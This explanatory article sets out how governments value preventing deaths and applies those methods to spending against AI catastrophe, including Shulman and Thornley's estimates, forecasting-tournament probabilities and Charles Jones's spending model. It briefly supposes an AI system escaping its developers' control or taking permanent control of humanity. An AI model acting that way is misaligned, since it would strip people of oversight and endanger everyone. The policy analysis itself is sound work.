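# Cost-benefit analysis of government spending to prevent AI catastrophe

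## How do governments put a money value on preventing deaths?

Cost-benefit analysis of government spending to prevent AI catastrophe is an attempt to estimate how much a government should pay to make a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence less likely. Such a disaster would kill very large numbers of people around the world or, at the extreme, everyone. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control, or people might use one to make a weapon they could not have made alone. Economists and philosophers who study the question mostly use a method that governments already apply to car safety, drinking water and factory smoke. They estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent on average, multiply that number by a sum of money for each death, and compare the result with the measure's cost.

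The number of deaths that spending would prevent is much less certain for AI than for car safety. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, and nobody has measured how much a given budget would lower it. The money value per death prevented is better established. US transport and health officials currently use about $14 million, and agencies have decades of practice with such figures. Any estimate of justified AI spending that starts from expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill) uses a value of this kind, often multiplied by millions or billions of people.

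### What the figure measures

Governments start with willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. In general, the VSL is the amount a person would pay divided by the reduction in risk, which here is $1,000 divided by 0.0001.

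*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers to common questions from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the term with a similar calculation. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the total is again $10 million.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small changes in the risk of death. It is not the price of a named person's life, or a sum that anyone would accept in return for certain death. For most people no such sum exists. Rescuers don't stop looking for a lost climber when the bill reaches $10 million, and the method doesn't imply that they should. The EPA proposed dropping the term because it suggests being forced to choose between your money and your life. The agency preferred "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million is the same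 as $10 per person per micro-risk. The agency also estimates that its regulations reduce each person's risk by no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year. The VSL applies to changes of roughly that size and may not hold for much larger ones.

A measure passes the cost-benefit test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, meaning its benefit-cost ratio is above 1. Some people will still lose. As the EPA explains, passing means only that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and the test doesn't require them to do so.

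### Wages and surveys

Most of the evidence comes from the higher wages employers have to offer to fill jobs with a greater risk of death. Economists match workers' wages to the fatality rates in their occupations and industries, then use regression to separate the pay associated with danger from the pay associated with education, experience or region. If workers with an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death earn $1,000 a year more than otherwise similar workers, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options provide a smaller body of similar evidence.

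These estimates are attractive because they come from choices involving real money. But the inference works only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. A roofer's pay may also compensate him for heat, dirt and the risk of nonfatal injury, and a regression that leaves these out will overstate how much of his pay is for the risk of death. People who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than the people a regulation protects. The deaths in the data are also mostly accidents among working-age adults, whereas pollution kills through disease. That difference may matter. The EPA believes there is enough evidence that people will pay more to avoid a death from cancer than an accidental death to justify a separate adjustment.

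Surveys can reach anyone and cover any risk. Researchers describe a small reduction in the chance of dying and ask respondents what they would pay for it. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. Respondents often offer about the same sum for a reduction of either size. The value of a statistical life (VSL) calculated from the smaller reduction is then nearly double the VSL from the larger one, so the result depends on which reduction the researcher asked about.

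Agencies deal with the scatter in these estimates by pooling studies. The EPA's first economic guidance, issued in 1983, reported values from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. Its present figure derives from 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of surveys. The literature has grown a great deal since. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), researchers at Resources for the Future, an independent institute in Washington, cite a recent review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 277 studies covering 49 countries. They judge the remaining uncertainty to be well within what public policy can tolerate. That seems fair for ordinary regulation, but adding studies reduces only random error. If most wage studies share a bias, the pooled estimate will still contain it.

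### Current US values

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current values took effect in March 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The entire increase comes from adjustments for prices and real incomes under a method the department adopted in 2013, not from new findings about how people regard risk.

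The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same value. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million per death prevented in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The department started from a literature review that found values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, took the midpoint of $9.0 million as its central estimate, and adjusted all three for inflation and real earnings. It assumes that the VSL will keep rising with real earnings by 1.117% a year, which brings the central value to $15.6 million in 2035.

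The agreement between the two departments is weak evidence that their figures are right, because both started from about $9 million more than a decade ago and have since made the same sort of adjustment. The HHS range, whose high value is more than three times its low one, better reflects how uncertain the figure is.

The EPA recommends a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, regardless of age or income. *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (Lubin, *Independent*) puts the current equivalent at around $11.7 million, citing the *New York Times*. Agencies do revise their VSL guidance under pressure. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued less than two years before and returned to its earlier method, partly because the guidance gave the appearance of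 inflating benefits to support rules the agency wanted.

### Regulations need an analysis, budgets do not

Presidents, rather than Congress, made this kind of analysis routine. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, President Carter first ordered a review of what major rules cost, and President Reagan centralised the review process and based it on cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still in force, requires federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, broadly those with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. Agencies submit their analyses to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a branch of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can send a rule back. Some departments go further than the order requires. DOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*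 extends the requirement to all of the department's rulemakings.

Circular A-4 is the OMB's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It is meant to standardize how agencies measure and report costs and benefits, so that reviewers can compare rules. Agencies must discuss the expected costs and benefits of their chosen option and of reasonable alternatives, consider indirect effects, and report estimates that reflect the full range of possible outcomes. The circular also covers the discount rate, which is the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. In 2026, HHS follows the 2003 version.

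An agency may have to publish an estimate of a rule's net benefits and then decide on other grounds. According to the EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis. Some other environmental laws forbid agencies from basing decisions on one, including the part of the Clean Air Act under which the EPA sets national air quality standards.

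Spending decisions depend even less on this method, and most AI safety proposals call for spending on research, on testing advanced models, or on staff who understand them. Executive Order 12866 covers regulations, whereas Congress decides appropriations and does not have to show that a programme's benefits exceed its costs or put a number on the deaths it would prevent. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on federal spending and revenue, not how many lives it would save. The OMB does have separate guidance for agencies that analyse their programmes, Circular A-94, and DOT applies its VSL to investments as well as regulations. But no general rule requires the government to fund a programme with a benefit-cost ratio of 50 ahead of one with a ratio of 2. Advocates of AI safety spending can cite a high ratio to legislators, who are free to ignore it. If a federal agency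 instead required AI developers to run safety tests, at a cost above the threshold, Executive Order 12866 would apply and the agency would have to estimate the costs and benefits.

### A worked rule

The EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles illustrates the calculation. These particles, also called PM2.5, are specks of soot and other matter no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The agency lowered the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In its announcement, which Hubbell and Krupnick reproduce, the agency forecast that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays. It put the net health benefits at up to $46 billion in 2032, with up to $77 in benefits for every $1 of cost.

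A reader can roughly reconstruct the agency's benefit-cost ratio. Benefits of about $46 billion, at $77 per dollar of cost, imply a cost of about $0.6 billion. Valuing the 4,500 deaths at a round $10 million each gives $45 billion, while valuing the 290,000 lost workdays at $400 each adds a little over $0.1 billion. The deaths therefore account for nearly all of the benefit, and dividing $45 billion by $0.6 billion gives a ratio of 75, close to the agency's 77.

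Economists can also use these numbers in a break-even analysis, which finds the smallest reduction in risk at which benefits equal cost. At $10 million per death, the standard would have to prevent 60 deaths to cover its $0.6 billion cost. At the HHS low value it would have to prevent about 91, and at the high value about 28. Even at the low value, the benefits would still cover the cost if the EPA had overstated the deaths prevented by a factor of nearly 50. For a rule like this one, the threefold uncertainty in the VSL doesn't change whether benefits exceed cost.

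The forecast assumes that places can meet the standard. Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, a summary of a filing by the Manhattan Institute and the Prime Mover Institute, object that wildfires account for 44% of particle pollution nationwide and that many areas cannot comply. If they are right, some of the 4,500 deaths will happen anyway. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups, along with the Trump administration's own request to strike down the rule, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They dispute the agency's legal authority and the quality of its scientific review. The agency could not lawfully have used the 77-to-1 ratio to set the level of the standard.

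### The EPA's decision of January 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change came with a rule on the kind of gas turbines that power stations and pipelines use. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the release of the economic analysis to 12 January, and the rule itself, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January.

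EPA (2026) gave uncertainty as its reason, arguing in its analysis of the rule that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the money value of cleaner air. It listed doubts about how many deaths a given concentration of pollution causes, how to value those deaths, and which discount rates to use. It especially criticized the shortcut of assigning one average dollar value to each ton of pollution, since a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also questioned whether it should count benefits in places where the air already meets the legal standard. The agency promised to keep reporting tons of emissions, to seek peer review of any new methods, and to put no dollar value on the health effects until it was confident enough in the modelling.

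The EPA still valued costs in dollars, estimating that the turbine rule would save industry a net $34 million to $87 million in present value at a 3% discount rate. It gave no dollar figure for health effects. The 2024 proposal, a stricter version of the rule, had come with an estimate of $107 million to $505 million in health benefits, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF, Allies Sue Trump EPA over Weakened Limits on Smog-Forming Pollution* (2026).

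Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that panels of the National Academies and the agency's own science advisers had repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. They add that cost estimates are uncertain too, since nobody can foresee how cheaply firms will learn to comply, yet the agency gave that problem a few lines and kept publishing costs. Hubbell has a stake in the argument because he led the EPA team that built the software behind the old estimates, but the point about costs holds regardless. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, made a related objection in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, saying that an agency that doubts its estimate can publish a range, as the EPA used to.

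Lubin quotes Marshall Burke, an environmental economist at Stanford, who went further and accused the administration of putting "zero value on human life". The EPA replied that not putting a dollar figure on health effects doesn't mean ignoring them, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. The commentary on Mondaq also calls the outcry overdone. Under the section of the Clean Air Act that governs new turbines, the agency looks for the best demonstrated technology at a reasonable cost, and courts have held since 1973 that it does not have to weigh that cost against the monetary value of cleaner air.

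The legal point is correct but narrow. Regulators, ministers and newspapers compare totals, and a benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to a total. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argues that benefits are easier to ignore when costs have a concrete dollar amount and benefits do not. The agency's objection to a national average value per ton has some merit, but the agency could address it by modeling places separately or widening the range, so it hardly justifies leaving the value out. No estimate for AI could meet the agency's standard. Decades of epidemiology link fine particles to early death, and if that evidence is too uncertain to be given a dollar value, then a probability of AI catastrophe that rests on expert opinion certainly is.

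The EPA has since extended the practice. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a sharply critical article first published in *Slate*, reports that by August 2026 the agency had left health benefits out of decisions on vehicle emissions, coal and oil power plants and wood products, and had done the same for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. It also reports that the agency no longer estimates the number of lives saved, which appears to conflict with Zeldin's assurance. In an Earthjustice petition, opponents of the February 2026 repeal of the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health make the same complaint. Outside researchers have begun to estimate the omitted harms. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of vehicle and power plant standards at about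 $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits.

On 16 March 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Sierra Club and other groups asked the D.C. Circuit to review the turbine rule. Five of them also petitioned the EPA to reconsider it, arguing that the agency had dropped the health estimates without notice or a chance to comment. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry filed a separate challenge. Jeff Holmstead, who headed the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, accepts that the agency must consider both costs and benefits. But he told NPR, in remarks republished by his law firm Bracewell (2026), that the courts have not ruled on exactly how it should do so.

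## What spending does a simple count of expected deaths justify?

Economists can apply the multiplication behind the EPA's fine-particle standard to much rarer events. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, began with a tsunami as destructive as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If one like it strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it causes an average of 2,500 deaths a year, which he weighed against the yearly cost of protection. Sirens, broadcasts and teaching people the warning signs would probably be worth the cost. Moving people away from most coasts would save more lives but probably not be worth it, because its yearly cost has to be weighed against an average of 2,500 deaths, not 250,000.

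For AI, analysts have to supply the probability themselves, and the sums they arrive at depend on whose estimate they use.

### Asteroids and a particle collider

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, set out the approach at length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) critical review of the book, goes through the calculations. Posner chose four dangers: asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle collider, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He also considered superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they would take decades of scientific advance.

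An asteroid 10 kilometres across could kill everyone. Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. He used such a low value because he thought people care much less, per unit of risk, about dangers with a probability below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for this persuasive.

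Posner then ran the calculation backwards. About $4 million a year was going into asteroid protection. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives the yearly probability at which the spending would match the expected loss, roughly 1 in 100 million. Scientists' estimates of the true probability were similar, so the budget looked about right. But a 2-kilometre asteroid, which might kill 1.5 billion people, strikes about once in 250,000 years. At $2 million per life the loss is $3 quadrillion, and $4 million a year would match it only if the yearly probability were about 1 in 800 million. Posner concluded that governments should spend more. (His two values of life also make the death of a quarter of humanity five times as costly as the death of everyone.)

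Parson objects that this test compares total spending with total expected loss, when a government needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If L is the loss, E the yearly spending, and P the probability that remains after that spending, Posner's test is satisfied when E = P × L. But if each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%, the best budget is E = a × P × L, so the test gives the right answer only when a equals 1. If no available measure lowers the probability, a is zero and the government should spend nothing, however large the loss. The objection applies equally to AI, because multiplying a probability by a number of deaths gives the value of removing the whole risk, and any real budget will remove only part of it.

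The collider case depended almost entirely on a guessed probability. Some people feared that a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory might start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the project's net benefit at $400 million before counting that danger. A 1 in 10 million chance each year of losing $600 trillion, added up over ten years and discounted, gave an expected cost of $500 million, which turned the gain into a loss of $100 million. When Parson instead used an upper bound of 1 in 500 million from scientists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, the expected cost fell to $10 million and the project's benefits again exceeded its costs.

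Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also analyzed the asteroid case, but he counted all future generations. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he assumed that humanity would otherwise last as long as *Homo erectus*, a related species that survived for about 1.8 million years, and found that halving this century's risk of an extinction-level impact would be worth far more than it would cost. Most of that value comes from the long horizon. If the risk is 1 in 100 million a year, it is about 1 in a million over a century, and halving it prevents around 4,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years at the same population, the same reduction in risk saves more than 6 billion expected years of life.

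*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* extends Matheny's approach to all man-made dangers, including AI. It estimates that halving them for a century would save 296 billion to 412 billion years of life. The paper gives two incompatible money values for this, $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion in one passage and $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion in another. Both count people not yet born at full weight, with no discounting, so neither is comparable with a calculation that counts only people alive today. Barrett (2017) had already found published values for preventing a global catastrophe that ranged from $10 billion to infinity, partly because authors defined the event differently.

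### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* stays much closer to what a US agency would do. It counts only American deaths, uses the Department of Transportation's VSL, and discounts at official rates. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and considers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as possible causes.

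Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he put the risk of existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. A constant risk of 1.85% per decade gives the same total over the century. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

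Both the constant rate and the death toll are open to question. Shulman and Thornley concede that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, though they add that people may be better prepared by then. They also treat Ord's entire 10% for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, but Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader. It could include an AI system taking permanent control while leaving most people alive, which would add little to a count of deaths.

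The calculation of benefits doesn't use the 17% or the 1.85%, so these doubts matter less than they seem to. Shulman and Thornley value a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which is worth the same whether the risk falls from 1.85% to 1.75% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. The starting level affects only how believable the cut is, because the package would have to remove about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk but half of a 0.2% risk.

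The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, water monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend that reduction as a modest judgement and do not derive it from evidence.

A catastrophe would kill at least five Americans in nine, so cutting the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Over 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the department's range for 2021, preventing them is worth $1.27 trillion. The authors assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the entire benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% for ten years divides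 the benefit by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6.

Some of the people the spending would save in 2035 are not born yet. They would be a small part of the population, but as children they would have most of their lives ahead of them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Counting only those years reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

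The authors regard these inputs as deliberately cautious. They also give a case closer to their own views, which uses a cut of 0.5 points, the department's central VSL for 2021, and a 3% discount rate.

| | Cautious case | Less cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
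| Value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Ratio to a $400 billion cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

The ratio rises about twelvefold. The higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5, and agencies already use both that VSL and that discount rate. The remaining factor of five comes from the input with the least evidence behind it, the authors' belief that the package would remove 0.5 points of risk instead of 0.1.

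Shulman and Thornley also test the cautious case against a threshold from medicine, where analysts often judge a treatment by its cost per year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older and more familiar threshold of $50,000, the benefit would halve to $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail the test. They think the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and has lagged behind inflation, but they believe many of the separate measures would pass even at that level.

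Other omissions make the calculation understate how much spending is justified. It leaves out deaths outside the United States and smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent.

### How much of this is about AI?

Very little of the $400 billion would go to AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise $319.6 billion of costs and round the total up to $400 billion. Nearly $300 billion is for protection against pandemics, including $176.4 billion to continue the biodefence plans in President Biden's 2023 budget for ten years and $122.4 billion to build and run a national network that monitors rivers and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Nuclear measures take at most $10 billion, and AI safety and governance take at most another $10 billion. AI's share is about 3% of the spending, although on their figures it accounts for more than half of the century's risk.

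Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much AI risk the $10 billion would remove. Most or all of the 0.1-point reduction could come from fewer pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if no global catastrophe were possible. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the measures cost less than that. The package could therefore pass even if its AI programme were useless. Advocates who quote the ratio of 1.6, or of 20, as the return on AI safety spending are mistaken, because those ratios are for the whole package and nobody has calculated one for the AI spending alone.

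The same inputs give the risk reduction an AI programme would need to break even. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme would need to cut it by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. That is equivalent to preventing about 2,800 expected American deaths in 2035. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the century works out at about 1% a decade, so the programme would need to remove roughly one part in 700 of that risk. This is a low requirement, but it depends on Ord's estimate, and other forecasters have given far smaller numbers for the near future.

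### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. More than 200 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes and human extinction. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion deaths.

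*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a blog post, uses Shulman and Thornley's method to convert the superforecasters' answers into dollars. It estimates the value of removing one-hundredth of the risk. The author admits to not having checked the calculations, but the main figure is easy to reconstruct. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If it killed 10% of an American population of about 375 million, the expected toll would be about 274,000 deaths, worth $1.9 trillion at $7 million each. One-hundredth of that is $19 billion, which falls to $8.4 billion after 28 years of discounting at 3%. Spread evenly over those years, this is about $300 million a year for every 1% of the risk removed.

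The superforecasters saw only a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which made the same cut worth $0.2 billion. The domain experts thought the danger was much greater. The post doesn't convert their forecasts into dollars, but the value rises in proportion to the probability.

| Value to the US of a 1% relative cut in AI risk (forecast probability in brackets) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
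|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | $0.2 billion (0.01%) | $8.4 billion (0.73%) | $5.9 billion (2.13%) |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | about $7 billion (0.35%) | about $58 billion (5%) | about $33 billion (12%) |
| Extinction, superforecasters | $0.02 billion (0.0001%) | $3.4 billion (0.03%) | $10.5 billion (0.38%) |
| Extinction, domain experts | about $4 billion (0.02%) | about $125 billion (1.1%) | about $83 billion (3%) |

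The columns overlap, so they can't be added together. Some values are lower for 2100 than for 2050, even though the risk is higher, because the calculation treats every death as happening at the end of the period and discounts it from that date.

Whether a $10 billion programme is worth its cost depends heavily on whose forecasts are used. On the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe by 2030, it would have to remove about half of all AI risk to break even, which is a lot to expect from research spending. On the experts' figures, it would have to remove only about 1.5%. For catastrophe by 2050, the required reduction falls to 1.2% on the superforecasters' figures and 0.17% on the experts'. A government that planned only to the end of this decade and believed the superforecasters could reasonably decide to spend its safety money elsewhere. The superforecasters put the risk of nuclear catastrophe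 by 2030 at 0.5%, so reducing that risk by 1% is worth $9.7 billion, about 50 times as much as the same reduction in AI risk. Over the period to 2050, the nuclear reduction is worth only two and a half times as much as the AI one.

The catastrophe rows are also too low, as the post acknowledges, because they assume that exactly 10% of people die. The catastrophe question also covers extinction, which kills ten times as many. A rough correction counts extinction at its full toll and every other catastrophe at 10%. This raises the value of a 1% cut by 2050 from $8.4 billion to about $11.5 billion on the superforecasters' figures, and from $58 billion to about $170 billion on the experts'.

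The assumed death toll also accounts for most of the gap between this calculation and Shulman and Thornley's. Under the post's assumptions, lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by 2050 is worth about $115 billion to the United States. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure for the same reduction is $646 billion. They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least 56% of people, compared with 10% in the post. The differences in dates, population and discounting nearly cancel out.

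There is no good way to decide between the two groups of forecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly soon, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Experts know the technology better, but people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would produce a figure between $8 billion and $58 billion, but it wouldn't make either forecast more reliable.

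### Bringing the probabilities up to date

The tournament forecasts are now four years old, and forecasters were already underestimating AI progress when they made them. Shulman and Thornley cite a comparison of predictions made in August 2021 with results from June 2022. On two of four tests of AI ability, the best systems scored outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing the result. Faster progress means dangerous systems might exist sooner, which matters most for the superforecasters' very low figure for 2030. It doesn't by itself prove that catastrophe is more likely, since it could also produce better safety tools.

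Some later forecasts are much higher. In 2025 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% over a period of five years or less before 2100, according to Shulman and Thornley. The superforecasters of 2022 had given 9% for almost the same event. The Metaculus users thought that an engineered pathogen would cause 23% of such declines, which leaves about 25 percentage points for AI, nuclear war and everything else. If AI accounted for all 25 points, a 1% cut in its risk by 2100 would be worth about $70 billion to the United States, compared with $5.9 billion using the superforecasters' figure. The $70 billion is a ceiling, because other causes must account for some of those points. Nobody can check any of these forecasts for decades, and the Metaculus figure may reflect who chooses to answer such questions as much as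 any new evidence.

The same calculation works for any newer forecast. With a $7 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, a 1% relative cut in the risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth about $11.5 billion for each percentage point of that risk if a tenth of the population would die, and about $115 billion if everyone would. But the forecast has to be about deaths, and many are not. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause either human extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment". In an earlier survey of such researchers, answers changed implausibly with small differences in wording. Even if the 5% is sound, part of it covers futures in which people lose control to machines but survive, and avoiding those futures adds nothing to a count of expected deaths prevented.

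## What share of national income does an economic model say to spend?

The calculations so far test a package with a fixed cost, so they can suggest that $400 billion is worth spending, but not whether $800 billion would be better. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the budget should be. He concludes that in most cases the United States should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on reducing the risk, and that the average across his simulations is about 8%. The logic of his model is standard, but his percentages appear to rest on a mismatch of units, and correcting it reduces the best budget in his central case to zero.

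### The decision problem

One typical person stands for the whole population. In the current period, which lasts T years, this person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, so c = y − x. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes for good. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

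Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, from consumption now. V is the utility of the rest of life for someone who survives, and β reduces its weight because it comes later. The person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. AI arrives whatever the person does.

The best x is the one at which a dollar is worth the same in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

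u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

On the left is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges the condition to give s, the share of income spent on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The share therefore depends on the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years as a multiple of yearly consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, the multiple is about 180. The formula resembles the one Parson used against Posner's asteroid test.

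For a first rough answer, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180. Their product is 1.8%.

### How spending lowers the risk

To get further, the model needs a formula for what money achieves. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The removable part shrinks exponentially as spending rises, so each extra dollar removes the same fraction of what remains of it, and therefore less risk than the dollar before.

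α has no obvious meaning, so Jones sets it by choosing a value for ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on reducing it. He assumes ξ is one-half. According to his slides from August 2025, this means that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

| Input | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
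| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

Jones also assumes a utility function in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's consumption, so halving their consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

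### The central case

Jones first solves the model approximately. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years. That reduces the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption, and discounting reduces it further to roughly 120. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1.2 years of income. Only half the risk can be removed, so the most it is worth spending is 0.6 years of income, or 60% of a year's GDP. Because spending has limited effect, Jones then subtracts 1/(ξT), which is 20%, leaving 40% of GDP.

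The exact solution is 15.8% of GDP, well below 40%. The shortcut understates how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as spending rises, and it leaves out the fact that consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more of it. When spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, two-thirds of the removable risk is gone, so another dollar removes only a third as much risk as the first did, compared with about half under the shortcut. Consumption has also fallen by 15.8%, which makes each remaining dollar of consumption about 40% more valuable.

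| Case | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
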